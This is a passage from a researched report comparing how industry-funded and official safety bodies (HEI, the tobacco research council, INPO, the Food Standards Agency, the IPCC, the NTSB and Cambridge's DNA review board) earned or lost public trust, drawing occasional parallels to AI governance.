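HEI's hardest test was a dispute about fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and come largely from burning fuel. From the mid-1970s, Harvard researchers followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years. *An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities* (1993) reported that, after allowing for smoking and other personal risks, the death rate was 26 percent higher in Steubenville, Ohio, the most polluted city, than in Portage, Wisconsin, the least polluted. A much larger study of American Cancer Society volunteers found a similar pattern in 1995. EPA relied partly on both studies when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997.

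Some scientists doubted that the researchers had fully accounted for smoking and inactivity, or had measured pollution over enough years. Industry and members of Congress wanted the raw data, which taxpayers had helped to pay for. Harvard refused because it had promised the participants confidentiality. Frank Speizer, one of the lead researchers, also worried about giving access to "biased groups", according to Common Dreams' *Why EPA's Secret Science Proposal Alarms Public Health Experts* (2018). The Harvard School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* recounts that Douglas Dockery, the study's lead author, came to Washington in 1997 and met protesters in white lab coats with signs reading "Harvard, release the data!" They worked for Citizens for a Sound Economy, an industry-backed group.

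In April 1997 Harvard asked the Health Effects Institute (HEI) to organise an independent reanalysis, and the Cancer Society later offered its data too. HEI's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000) describes how the overseers and researchers were chosen. HEI appointed nine experts to oversee the work, excluding anyone who had worked on either study but accepting people who had criticised them. Two of the nine, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published doubts about this kind of evidence. Thirteen research teams applied to do the reanalysis. The experts checked for ties to the original researchers and for advocacy about the new limits, then recommended a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

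Under a written agreement in March 1998, the original researchers kept ownership of their data but gave Krewski's team full access on a secure computer system. The team had to protect the participants' identities and return or dispose of its copies at the end. HEI presented the analysis plan for public comment that April, two years before the results came out, which made it hard for anyone to change the test afterwards.

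Auditors first checked samples of the data. They found a few errors, including 14 deaths missing from the Six Cities analysis, but none that mattered much. Krewski's team then recalculated the main results:

| Study | Adults | Gap in fine particles between cleanest and dirtiest city | Extra deaths, original | Extra deaths, reanalysis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six Cities | 8,111 | 18.6 µg/m³ | 26% | 28% |
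| Cancer Society | 552,138 | 24.5 µg/m³ | 17% | 18% |

Next the team tested how robust the finding was. Adjusting for marital status, lung function and physical activity barely changed it. But in the Six Cities data, the link weakened substantially when the team allowed for the fall in pollution over the years, though it remained statistically significant. In the Cancer Society data, it weakened when the team added sulfur dioxide, another pollutant from burning coal and oil. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible.

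HEI had therefore confirmed the calculations but left real doubt about how much harm fine particles do on their own. EPA, which was providing half of HEI's funding, can't have welcomed the sulfur dioxide result, since its new limits were for fine particles.

### The attacks that followed

The original researchers had cooperated throughout, and HEI printed their comments in the same volume. The car makers kept funding HEI, but this is less impressive given that coal-burning power companies, who weren't funding it, had at least as much to lose from the new limits. According to Inside Climate News, groups allied with the fossil fuel and tobacco industries had led the effort to discredit the studies. The reanalysis didn't end the demand for the raw data.

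In August 2013 Lamar Smith, the Republican chairman of the House Science Committee, subpoenaed EPA for the data so that he could give it to "independent" scientists (Physics Today's *Congressional committee subpoenas EPA for pollution study data*, 2013). The committee's senior Democrat replied that the HEI reanalysis had taken 30 researchers three years, and that one of the scientists Smith had in mind didn't have his own institute's backing (House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Johnson Expresses Serious Concerns over EPA Subpoena*). In January 2021 EPA issued a rule that would have given "lesser consideration" to important studies without public data. Health experts feared for these two studies in particular, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. A federal court threw the rule out within weeks.

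The critics had a fair point about secrecy. They had asked for the data, and HEI instead offered them a referee, which doesn't help anyone who distrusts the referee. A better answer was new evidence, which came in 2017 when another Harvard team used records that other scientists can also obtain, from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. The team again found that fine particles raise death rates, even at levels below the legal limit, according to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*.

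EPA cut the annual limit from 12 to 9 µg/m³ in 2024. Its independent scientific advisers had split over the old limit in 2020, but this time all agreed that it was too high. Most of the advisers were new, though one of the two who served both times did change position. Industry groups and about two dozen states sued. Under President Trump, EPA itself asked the court to cancel the new limit.

The D.C. Circuit judges refused in June 2026, in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). Most of the case was about costs and EPA's legal powers. The challengers also argued that the evidence couldn't support a limit as low as 9, but the judges observed that the challengers hadn't accused EPA of overlooking any important study. Courts defer to the agency's scientific judgment, so the ruling doesn't prove that 9 is the right number. By October several free-market groups had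 asked the Supreme Court to take the case, according to Watts Up With That?'s *CFACT joins allies in urging Supreme Court to hear challenge* (2026).

In January EPA had also stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles, because it thought the old figures gave "false precision and confidence" (quoted in Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations*, 2026). *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (2026), a commentary in The Regulatory Review, agreed that EPA had exaggerated the benefits but objected to leaving them out altogether. HEI could never have settled this part of the dispute, because no one can work out from data how much cleaner air is worth paying for.

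### The tobacco industry's research council

In mid-December 1953 the heads of the biggest American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York, alarmed by research linking smoking to lung cancer. They turned to the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. One of the firm's memos that month referred to "a serious problem of public relations", according to PBS's *A Council of War*. Together they founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which Hill & Knowlton ran from one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building, according to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*.

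The committee introduced itself on 4 January 1954 with a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". It ran in more than 400 newspapers and was meant to reach 43 million people, according to *TIRC Announced*. The companies promised to support research on smoking and health, with advice from a board of distinguished outside scientists. By 1958 the industry had conceded that one organisation could hardly manage both research and public relations (SNAC's *New York (State). Dept. of Law*), so it created the Tobacco Institute to handle publicity. The research body became the Council for Tobacco Research in 1964.

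By then it looked a little like HEI, with outside scientists reviewing grant applications. But internal documents from the cigarette company Brown & Williamson showed that lawyers for the major companies had also made "special project" grants to scores of scientists and organisations in the 1970s and 1980s, bypassing the scientific board. The Los Angeles Times' *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding* (1994) reported that the lawyers steered the money to scientists whose work might help defend the industry in court. A medical journal article, *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), examined the same documents and how the industry used the research to influence public policy. When the US government sued the companies, the Department of Justice (2003) set out evidence that lawyers recommended projects and the companies approved them. Judge Gladys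 Kessler, who ruled against the companies in 2006, called the original committee "a sophisticated public relations vehicle", in a passage quoted by TobaccoTactics.

The scientists who took the money could have been honest. A sponsor can mislead people with sound research by funding only studies whose results can't hurt it. A good study of how cancer runs in families, for example, doesn't test whether cigarettes cause it.

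Control over publication is just as useful to a sponsor. Suppose a product is harmful and its sponsor pays for ten good studies, each with an 80 percent chance of detecting the harm. About eight will detect it and two will miss it. If the sponsor can keep those eight from being published, the public sees only two honest studies that found no harm.

The council closed in 1999 after the cigarette companies' Master Settlement Agreement with American states, according to SourceWatch's *Council for Tobacco Research*. For 45 years it had let the companies tell worried smokers that scientists were still looking into whether smoking causes lung cancer, even after the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that it does.

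### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the owners of America's nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Teams that include experienced staff from other companies' plants visit each site, and INPO grades the plant. Its board consists of executives from the companies it inspects. INPO also has an advisory council of 9 to 15 people, mainly from outside the industry, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*.

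INPO keeps the grades confidential. Chief executives meet several times a year and must attend the meeting where they discuss the evaluations. In Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, called the chief executives' involvement "the key to the success of INPO". He said he always knew what was going on at his company's two nuclear units, but was less clear about its coal-burning ones.

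The executives have financial reasons to care about one another's grades. Under the Price-Anderson Act, every reactor owner must contribute if the damages from a serious accident anywhere in the country exceed the plant's own liability insurance, and the bill can now top $150 million per reactor. The nuclear blogger Jack Devanney calls this a "suicide pact", and thinks Three Mile Island made the industry realize it. Joining INPO is voluntary in theory, but he says a plant that didn't belong would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. A single mutual insurer, owned by its members, covers essentially all the property of American nuclear utilities, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed*. The owner of a well-run plant therefore wants INPO to be strict with the badly run ones.

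The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has enough confidence in INPO to write official reports with it, most recently *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026). Two congressmen who asked for an official review of the relationship in 1990 also thought INPO's evaluations could usefully supplement the NRC's work, if the NRC used them properly (GAO, 1991).

The public has to trust the NRC's judgment of INPO. A group connected with the consumer advocate Ralph Nader sued for safety reports that INPO had shared with the NRC. In 1992 an appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep them secret, because INPO had supplied them voluntarily and didn't normally release them to the public. Secrecy probably makes plant staff franker about their mistakes, but it also means that people living near a reactor can't tell how strict the inspections are.

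American nuclear plants have become safer since 1979, but it is hard to say how much INPO contributed. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by 2000, and no American power reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island. But the NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and electricity deregulation later rewarded plants that ran without interruption. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and mergers raised nuclear plants' operating performance by about 10 percent.

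INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither INPO's inspectors nor the NRC's had caught it.

### What separated the three

| | Health Effects Institute | Tobacco research council | Institute of Nuclear Power Operations |
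| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who pays | EPA and car makers, half each | Cigarette companies | Plant owners |
| Who chooses the work | Independent scientists | Outside scientists for ordinary grants, company lawyers for special projects | INPO, under a board of plant owners' executives |
| Who sees the results | Everyone | Everyone for some work, but lawyers controlled much of the rest | Plant owners, and the regulator in part |
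| What a funder risks if the body is too lenient | More fights with EPA | Very little for decades | A share of the bill for someone else's accident |

A safety body can do useful work without mixed funding, as INPO seems to. Mixed funding matters more when two sides are fighting in public and each suspects the other's research, as EPA and the car makers did.

An outside scientific board isn't enough. The tobacco council had one, but the tobacco lawyers had a way around it, which HEI's funders lacked. Outsiders learned this about the council only from internal documents, decades after it began, so an organisation's published rules are a poor guide unless somebody independent can check how it spends its money.

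When harm caused by one company would hurt its whole industry, the companies may work together to prevent the harm or to cast doubt on the evidence for it. A meltdown is sudden and public, and everyone knows whose reactor it was, so the other owners gain by preventing it. Proof that one cigarette brand caused cancer would also have hurt every cigarette company, but smokers died one at a time, often decades after they started, so the companies had a common reason to keep the question open. AI could resemble either industry, depending on whether its worst harms are sudden and easy to trace to one company's model.

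Three cases with known outcomes can't prove which feature makes an industry-funded body believable, because the cases differ in several features at once. Government may explain as much as any of those features, since EPA and the NRC could act if HEI or INPO failed, whereas no federal agency had broad authority over cigarettes until 2009. HEI's reanalysis also happened to confirm what the government already believed, and nobody knows how environmental groups would have treated it if it had found no effect. The evidence is also uneven, because lawsuits and leaks exposed millions of pages of the tobacco industry's private papers, and nobody has searched HEI's or INPO's files as thoroughly.

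## How have official bodies won back trust after losing it?

Official bodies seem to win back trust most reliably when a government takes responsibility for safety away from the people who promote the industry and lets outsiders watch the work. Britain did this after mad cow disease, and within a few years British people trusted their food more than people in five other European countries trusted theirs. The United Nations climate panel, now a model for panels on AI, tightened its rules after a scandal in 2009, but conservative Americans still had little trust in climate scientists years later.

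Many Britons thought officials had played down a danger to protect farmers, while critics of the climate panel thought scientists were exaggerating one. AI warnings are also suspected mostly of exaggeration, so the climate panel's attempt to win back trust is the closer parallel, though it was the less successful of the two.

### The assurances about British beef

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, destroys the brains of cattle. Vets identified it in Britain in 1986, and officials expected it to behave like scrapie, a disease of sheep that doesn't seem to infect people. They still took precautions, and in 1989 the government banned the riskiest parts of cattle, such as the brain and spinal cord, from human food.

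During the BSE epidemic in British cattle, ministers told everyone to carry on eating beef. In May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a hamburger in front of television cameras. The epidemic peaked at 36,771 cases a year in 1992–93, according to The Independent's *How one cow's death led to an epidemic*, and in 1993 the government's chief medical officer repeated that beef was safe. Stephen Churchill, aged 19, died in 1995 of a new human brain disease, variant CJD. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary told Parliament that exposure to BSE was the best explanation for such cases. Variant CJD has killed 178 people in Britain.

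Lord Phillips, a senior judge, then led a public inquiry that held 138 days of hearings. He concluded that the government had not lied but had believed the risk to people was remote and had been preoccupied with preventing panic. He did find some secrecy, especially in early 1987, when senior officials restricted what government vets could share about the new disease, partly out of concern for exports.

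The BSE Inquiry (2000) mainly criticised how officials had reassured the public. It found that they never told people their view of the risk to humans had changed, though they didn't hide the growing evidence against the scrapie theory. Some also failed to explain that beef was safe only if the industry followed the precautions. People took "beef is safe" to mean that humans couldn't catch the disease. Ministers mostly believed what they were saying, but many people still felt betrayed when they learned that humans could catch it.

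### Taking food safety from the farm ministry

The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food had to protect people who ate beef and help the farmers who sold it. In 1997 the nutrition scientist Philip James wrote a report for Tony Blair on how to replace this arrangement. "Secrecy characterises decision-making", James wrote in a passage quoted in Marketing Week's *A Grubby Business*, and he added that people thought political and industrial interests were deciding questions of food safety. The Royal Society, Britain's national science academy, also told the government that the system neither worked properly nor commanded public confidence, and partly blamed conflicts of interest inside the ministry.

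*The Food Standards Agency* (1998) set out the British government's plan for a new agency. The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food published it, even though the plan would take away the ministry's own powers. The agency would answer to Parliament through health ministers. Its board members would serve as individuals, not as representatives of farmers, shops or anyone else. They could publish their advice, and ministers who rejected it would have to explain why in public. Ministers could give the agency orders if it broke its legal principles, but they couldn't stop it from publishing a recommendation they disliked.

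The plan included the food industry. Experts with industry ties could advise the agency if they declared their interests publicly, though they might have to stay out of some decisions. Food businesses would pay part of the agency's costs. The government also wanted the agency to avoid "unjustified alarm", which is a little worrying, because fear of causing alarm had led to the false assurances about beef.

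The Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000. Its first chairman, Krebs (2005), wrote after five years that the board had held every meeting on food policy in public, usually with 50 to 100 people watching. Another 1,800 watched his last meeting online. They could watch the decisions, which is different from having a say in them. Krebs contrasted this openness with the old habit of "decide, announce and defend". As an example of honesty about uncertainty, he said the agency had openly discussed the possibility that BSE had infected sheep while the answer was still unknown.

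Not every part of government learned to be more open. In 2001 a member of the BSE inquiry complained, in an interview reported by Just Food, that ministers handling a foot-and-mouth outbreak still cared more about avoiding criticism than about openness.

### Did trust in food safety rise?

Trust in the Food Standards Agency (FSA) was high within two years, but nobody knows how much of this was a recovery. A health minister told Parliament that the farm ministry had run no similar surveys before 2000, according to Hansard (2002), the official record of debates. The FSA later changed its survey questions several times. The figures below also draw on Just Food's summary of the first survey, Atkinson (2010) in *Quarterly public attitudes tracker*, and the FSA's *Consumer Insights Tracker* (2025).

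| Date | What people said about the FSA | Share | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2000 | Viewed it positively, once made aware of it | 52% | Just Food |
| Published February 2002 | Trusted it (people aware of it) | about 80% | Hansard |
| September 2008 | An organisation they can trust | 50% | Atkinson |
| December 2009 | Same question | 44% | Atkinson |
| March 2010 | Same question | 50% | Atkinson |
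| December 2024 | Trusted it to do its job (people with some knowledge of it) | 57% | Food Standards Agency |
| May 2025 | Same question | 66% | Food Standards Agency |
| September 2025 | Same question | 63% | Food Standards Agency |

The drop from 80 to 50 percent may not be a real fall in trust. In 2008 the agency moved its trust question from an annual survey about food to a quarterly one covering many subjects, and it warned readers not to compare the results. Even answers to the same question were unstable, rising six points in the three months to March 2010. The agency suspected that the wording, question order and answer scale affected the results. In the March 2010 survey, 63 percent were confident in the FSA's role in protecting their health, well above the 50 percent who trusted it. In *Quarterly Public Attitudes Tracker*, a review the agency commissioned, Bryson and Purdon (2010)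 thought the different answer scales were a key reason for gaps like this.

The best evidence of a real rise comes from a question the agency asked throughout the decade, starting in 2001, about how confident people were in *all* the organisations that protect them from unsafe food. Atkinson reports a relatively steady increase, to 59 percent in March 2010.

In an EU-funded survey of people in Britain, Denmark, Germany, Italy, Norway and Portugal, the British scored highest on an index of trust in food. The researchers saw this as a response to the measures taken after BSE, according to Times Higher Education (2004). But without a similar survey from before the crisis, they couldn't rule out that the British had always been unusually trusting.

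Other explanations are possible. Deaths from variant CJD peaked at 28 in 2000, the year the agency opened, and fell to five in 2005, and news coverage fell with them. Just Food's *UK consumer concern over food safety declines* reports that the share of people concerned about BSE dropped from 61 to 45 percent between 2000 and 2002, but that concern about genetically modified food also dropped, from 43 to 36 percent. If that smaller drop shows how fast food scares fade anyway, the agency could account for at most about nine points of the 16-point drop in concern about BSE.

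Supermarkets may deserve some of the credit too. Wales, Harvey and Warde (2006), in *Recuperating from BSE*, asked how "the villain of Europe" came to have the highest reported trust in food safety. They think the new agency mattered, but that it fitted in with the growing power of large retailers, which were tightening control over their suppliers. This can work even if shoppers don't believe what supermarkets tell them. In the six-country survey, only about 10 percent trusted supermarket chains to tell the truth about a food scare, and fewer trusted food processors, according to Innovations Report's *Europeans’ trust in food highest for fruits and vegetables*. Consumer organisations, food experts and government bodies were trusted most.

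Trust in the Food Standards Agency can also fall for reasons the agency doesn't control. It fell between late 2022 and mid-2023, when trust in government as a whole reached a record low, and the agency noted that the two trends matched. The agency's *Food and You 2* surveys show that trust in it had risen again by 2025.

### The climate panel's bad winter

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a UN body whose volunteer scientists summarise climate research for governments. In November 2009 someone published more than 1,000 emails stolen from climate researchers at the University of East Anglia, some of whom had written parts of the panel's reports. In one email, the head of their research unit promised a colleague that he would keep two papers out of the next report. The report cited both papers, but the email looked like proof that insiders were suppressing doubts. A review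 led by the former civil servant Muir Russell concluded in July 2010 that the researchers were honest and rigorous but had not been open enough.

Then the panel had to admit a bad mistake of its own. It had written in its 2007 assessment that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, a date it took from a campaign group's report that had relied on a magazine article. Some reviewers had questioned the passage before publication. When an Indian government paper disputed that the glaciers were melting unusually fast, the panel's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, called the paper "voodoo science". Critics also objected that Pachauri advised energy companies and sat on their boards, although he said he gave away everything they paid him.

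In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review how the panel worked. PBS's *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat* (2010) points out that the reviewers looked at the panel's procedures, not its science. The Health Effects Institute's team had recalculated results for air pollution, but these reviewers didn't recalculate any, so people who thought the panel's conclusions were wrong got no new evidence about them.

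### New rules for the panel

The InterAcademy Council concluded that the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had been "a success" and "serves society well", but recommended fundamental reforms to the panel's management, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference by InterAcademy Council on its Review* (2010). The council wanted a strict conflict-of-interest policy for the panel's leaders, authors, reviewers and staff. It also wanted the chair to serve for only one assessment, instead of up to two six-year terms.

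The panel's member governments adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in May 2011. It requires people in these roles to declare professional and financial interests that could impair their objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. A strongly held opinion may count as a bias, but it isn't a conflict of interest if the scientist has nothing to gain personally from it. The panel tries to deal with bias by choosing authors with a range of views. So the rules address the suspicion that scientists are paid to raise the alarm much better than the suspicion that they all think alike.

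The reviewers thought the existing checks for errors were thorough but poorly enforced. They wanted the review editors, who oversee the authors' replies to comments, to use their full authority and make sure reports reflected genuine controversies, according to Environmental Protection's *IAC Recommends Basic Reform of IPCC Management Structure* (2010). The panel also adopted a written procedure for handling errors in published reports. Anyone can point out a possible error, the scientists responsible for that part of the report must assess it, and the panel publishes a correction if they confirm it.

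The guidance on uncertainty changed too. Authors now judge how strong the evidence is (limited, medium or robust) and how well it agrees (low, medium or high), and combine the two into a level of confidence. They add a probability only if the evidence supports one, and the terms for it have fixed meanings. "Likely" means at least 66 percent and "very likely" at least 90 percent. In the glacier passage, the authors had called the likelihood "very high" based on one bad source, which these rules would not allow.

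The panel's definitions help experts more than ordinary readers. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found in 2009 that people tended to take "very likely" to mean much less than 90 percent, even when they could consult the definitions.

The panel was less willing to let outsiders in. SCNAT's *Review of the IPCC Assessment Procedure* notes that the reviewers had suggested a new executive committee with members from outside the panel, or even from outside climate science, to strengthen the panel's independence. The panel set up the committee but filled it with its own officers. Pachauri stayed on as chairman until 2015.

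### Who stopped trusting climate scientists?

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) compared national surveys from 2008 and 2010 and found that Americans had become less worried about climate change and less trusting of scientists. The share who thought global warming was happening fell from 71 to 57 percent. An earlier working paper with the same title found the loss of trust mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. Even then, Americans as a whole trusted scientists more than any other source of information on global warming.

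The loss was probably temporary for the public as a whole. By September 2012, 70 percent again thought global warming was happening. According to Stanford University's *Trust in Scientists*, 72 percent of Americans in 2006 and 74 percent in 2020 at least moderately trusted scientists' statements about the environment. These two surveys could have missed a dip in between, so they don't contradict the findings for 2010.

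The new rules probably contributed little to the recovery, because few Americans can have heard of them. The scandal dropped out of the news, and the emails may not have caused all of the decline. Unemployment had risen sharply since 2008, and Congress was fighting over health care. The Stanford researcher Jon Krosnick, quoted in Big Think's *Stanford researcher data show that Climategate has had limited impact*, pointed to the weather. He thought people who distrusted climate scientists took the relatively cool weather of 2008 as evidence that warming had stopped.

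The partisan split outlasted the reforms. In 2016, five years after the panel adopted its new rules, the Pew Research Center found that 70 percent of liberal Democrats trusted climate scientists "a lot" to give full and accurate information about the causes of climate change, compared with only 15 percent of conservative Republicans. Disclosing conflicts of interest can do little to reassure people who object to the policies that a finding seems to require.

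Most governments kept their confidence in the panel. The IPCC (2010) collected their written comments on the review as part of an orderly process of reform. In 2015, the countries that negotiated the Paris climate agreement invited the panel to write a special report on 1.5°C of warming. American officials split along the same lines as voters. The Republican-led House of Representatives voted in February 2011 to end US funding for the panel, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered the country to withdraw from it.

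Maibach (2011) reports that the emails also reduced belief in global warming among American television meteorologists, who were better informed than the average voter, and possibly reduced their trust in climate scientists. Viewers trust these meteorologists, so the forecasters' doubts could spread further than most people's.

### Crash investigators outside the transport department

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) shows how a body can be useful with very little power. Congress created the board in 1967 to investigate transport accidents and placed it inside the new Department of Transportation, which supplied its money and administrative support. The department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, so the board depended on a department whose mistakes it might have to expose. EBSCO's *National Transportation Safety Board and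 Forensics* describes the early board as open to political manipulation.

The US Congress removed the National Transportation Safety Board from the Department of Transportation in April 1975. Congress explained in the law that the board's investigators might have to criticise other agencies, and that no agency could do this properly unless it was "totally separate and independent". A crash the year before had shown why such criticism mattered. After a DC-10 lost a cargo door over Ontario in 1972, the board recommended changes to the design, but the Federal Aviation Administration accepted an informal promise from the manufacturer instead of ordering repairs. In March 1974 the door of another DC-10 blew off near Paris, killing all 346 people on board.

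The separation was incomplete, because the FAA still had a legal duty to promote aviation as well as make it safe. Congress removed the duty to promote in 1996, after a ValuJet airliner crashed in Florida. By then the investigators had been independent for 21 years.

The National Transportation Safety Board determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends ways to prevent another. It doesn't decide blame or liability, and it can't order anyone to act, as its former chairman Hart explained in his slides. Federal law also bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to dispute the wording. The five board members normally debate and vote on major reports in public, and the board publishes the evidence its investigators collected.

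The board then tracks what happens to its advice. The transport secretary must answer each recommendation to the department within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The board judges whether the response is acceptable and publishes the result, so anyone can see which advice an agency ignored. By 2017 it had made more than 14,500 recommendations, and recipients had acted on over 80 percent of them, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Video Celebrates Fifty Years of Safety Advances* (2017). That is good evidence that officials and companies take the board seriously, though easy and hard changes count equally in the figure, and some recipients would have acted anyway.

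Companies take part in the board's investigations, which looks like a conflict of interest. After a crash, the board usually needs the manufacturer's engineers to explain how the aircraft works. They can help establish the facts and propose conclusions, but they don't take part in the board's analysis or vote. In 2024 the board restricted Boeing's access to information about a panel that blew off one of its planes, because the company had discussed the investigation with journalists without permission. The arrangement still causes concern. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board* (2006) listed lobbying of the board's officials and the use of impartial outside experts among the issues for Congress.

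Pilots have reason to be wary of the board, since its investigators often find that a pilot made a mistake. Yet the international pilots' federation wrote that "Congress was right" to make the board independent (IFALPA, 2017). The federation also strongly supported a 2016 change to international aviation rules requiring accident investigators to be independent.

We don't know whether the separation raised *public* trust, because there seems to be no survey from before and after 1975. Flying has become far safer since then, but better engines, navigation and training also contributed. The board has an easier job than a body that warns of future dangers, because it can examine wreckage and recordings from an accident that everyone agrees took place. Its independence is not guaranteed. The president nominates its members, and in May 2025 President Trump removed its vice chairman, Alvin Brown,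 before his term ended.

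## Does giving the public a say make safety bodies more credible?

Giving the public a say seems to make a safety body more credible when people can still influence the decision. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked a panel of residents to judge the dangers of genetic engineering, and scientists on both sides praised the panel's work. Britain held a much larger debate on genetically modified crops in 2003, but many participants thought the government had already made up its mind.

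The elite network claim, that a small, connected group uses AI risk to gain control over policy, is partly a complaint about who decides. Making experts independent of industry doesn't answer that complaint, because independent experts are also a small group.

### Scientists alone at Asilomar

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In 1974 leading researchers asked their colleagues to stop certain experiments, and in February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California to decide how to resume them.

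They matched precautions to the estimated danger. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them, and a few had to be postponed. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines along these lines in 1976, with four levels of laboratory containment from P1 to P4.

The scientists who met at Asilomar had given up months of work in a competitive field before anyone was hurt, which is good evidence that they were sincere. Senator Edward Kennedy still complained that they were making public policy in private. The organisers also limited the agenda to laboratory safety, leaving out biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people. According to a critique published by the Center for Genetics and Society, an American advocacy group, Asilomar's real legacy is this model of scientific self-regulation, more than any particular rule.

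The narrow agenda had a practical advantage, because a meeting that also argued about weapons and human genetics might never have agreed on any safety rules. But it meant the people who wanted to do the research decided which of its dangers counted.

### The Cambridge review board

In the summer of 1976, the Cambridge city council considered Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory. After two public hearings, the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to appoint a review board.

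Many people told Sullivan, the Cambridge City Manager, to form a panel of supporters, opponents and some neutral citizens. He explained in a letter to the council that he had rejected this because he expected it to create antagonism (Cambridge City Manager, 1976). He instead named nine residents, whom Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, described as laymen. They included a nun who worked as a nurse, a physician and a clerk at a typewriter ribbon company. Cambridge Day, which gives the number of members as seven rather than nine, reports that none had experience of biology research.

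The board worked like a jury and heard arguments from both sides. It met twice a week for four months, double the time Sullivan had allowed. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people, followed by 25 hours of deliberation. The members unanimously concluded that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's.

In February 1977 the Cambridge City Council made almost all of the board's recommendations law. The ordinance required laboratories to train all their staff in safety and to write a manual of procedures, which a new city biohazards committee would review. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, the leading opponent of the DNA research, first proposed a complete ban. When that failed, he joined the other eight councillors in voting for the board's rules, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*.

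The best evidence that people believed the board is the praise it received from the losing side. George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard who opposed the research, said the board had done "a very important and highly successful job educating itself". The Harvard Crimson reported that Matthew Meselson, who chaired Harvard's biochemistry department and disagreed with Wald about the research, was also impressed.

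The council had asked for the disputed experiments to stop while it waited for advice, and the board was free to recommend a ban, even if a cynic could say that the universities got what they wanted with a few extra rules. The city also kept using the arrangement. In 1980 it recalled the board to study commercial manufacturing with recombinant DNA (McKibben, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*, 1980). The Cambridge Public Health Department's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) still includes the biohazards committee, now called the biosafety committee. By then Cambridge was one of the world's main centers of biotechnology, so the extra rules can't have done the industry much harm.

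Nobody seems to have surveyed the city's other residents, so we don't know whether the board reassured people who weren't following the dispute. The board also took on part of Asilomar's agenda, since the council had asked it only whether the research might harm residents. Its report had little for anyone who thought humans shouldn't redesign living things at all.

### Embryos and the 14-day limit

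Britain had to deal with that kind of moral objection after the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born there in 1978. IVF also made it possible to study human embryos in the laboratory. Some people thought this research could prevent disease and infertility, while others thought it amounted to killing, and safety testing could not settle the disagreement.

In 1982 the government appointed a committee of 16 under Mary Warnock, a philosopher. It had doctors and a leading embryologist, but also lawyers, social workers and a theologian. Its 1984 report recommended allowing research on embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation, under a new licensing authority. Three members dissented because they wanted no embryo research at all.

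The 14-day limit had a biological basis. Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule* explains that before that stage an embryo has no trace of a spinal cord or nervous system, so it can't suffer. But 13 or 15 days would have been almost as easy to defend. Warnock wanted a limit anyone could check, and BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her remark that "everyone can count up to 14". In an interview BioEdge excerpted, she said the proposals got through Parliament only because they included a definite number of days, after which keeping an embryo alive would be a crime.

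They took years to get through Parliament. In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 in favour of a bill that would in effect have banned embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. Scientists and patients then spent years making their case, and in 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to allow the research. That year's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act put the 14-day rule into law and created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) to license clinics and researchers. According to the UK government, it was the first such regulatory framework in the world. The law barred doctors and embryo researchers from chairing the authority and required them to make up less than half of its other members.

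### Why did the embryo rules last?

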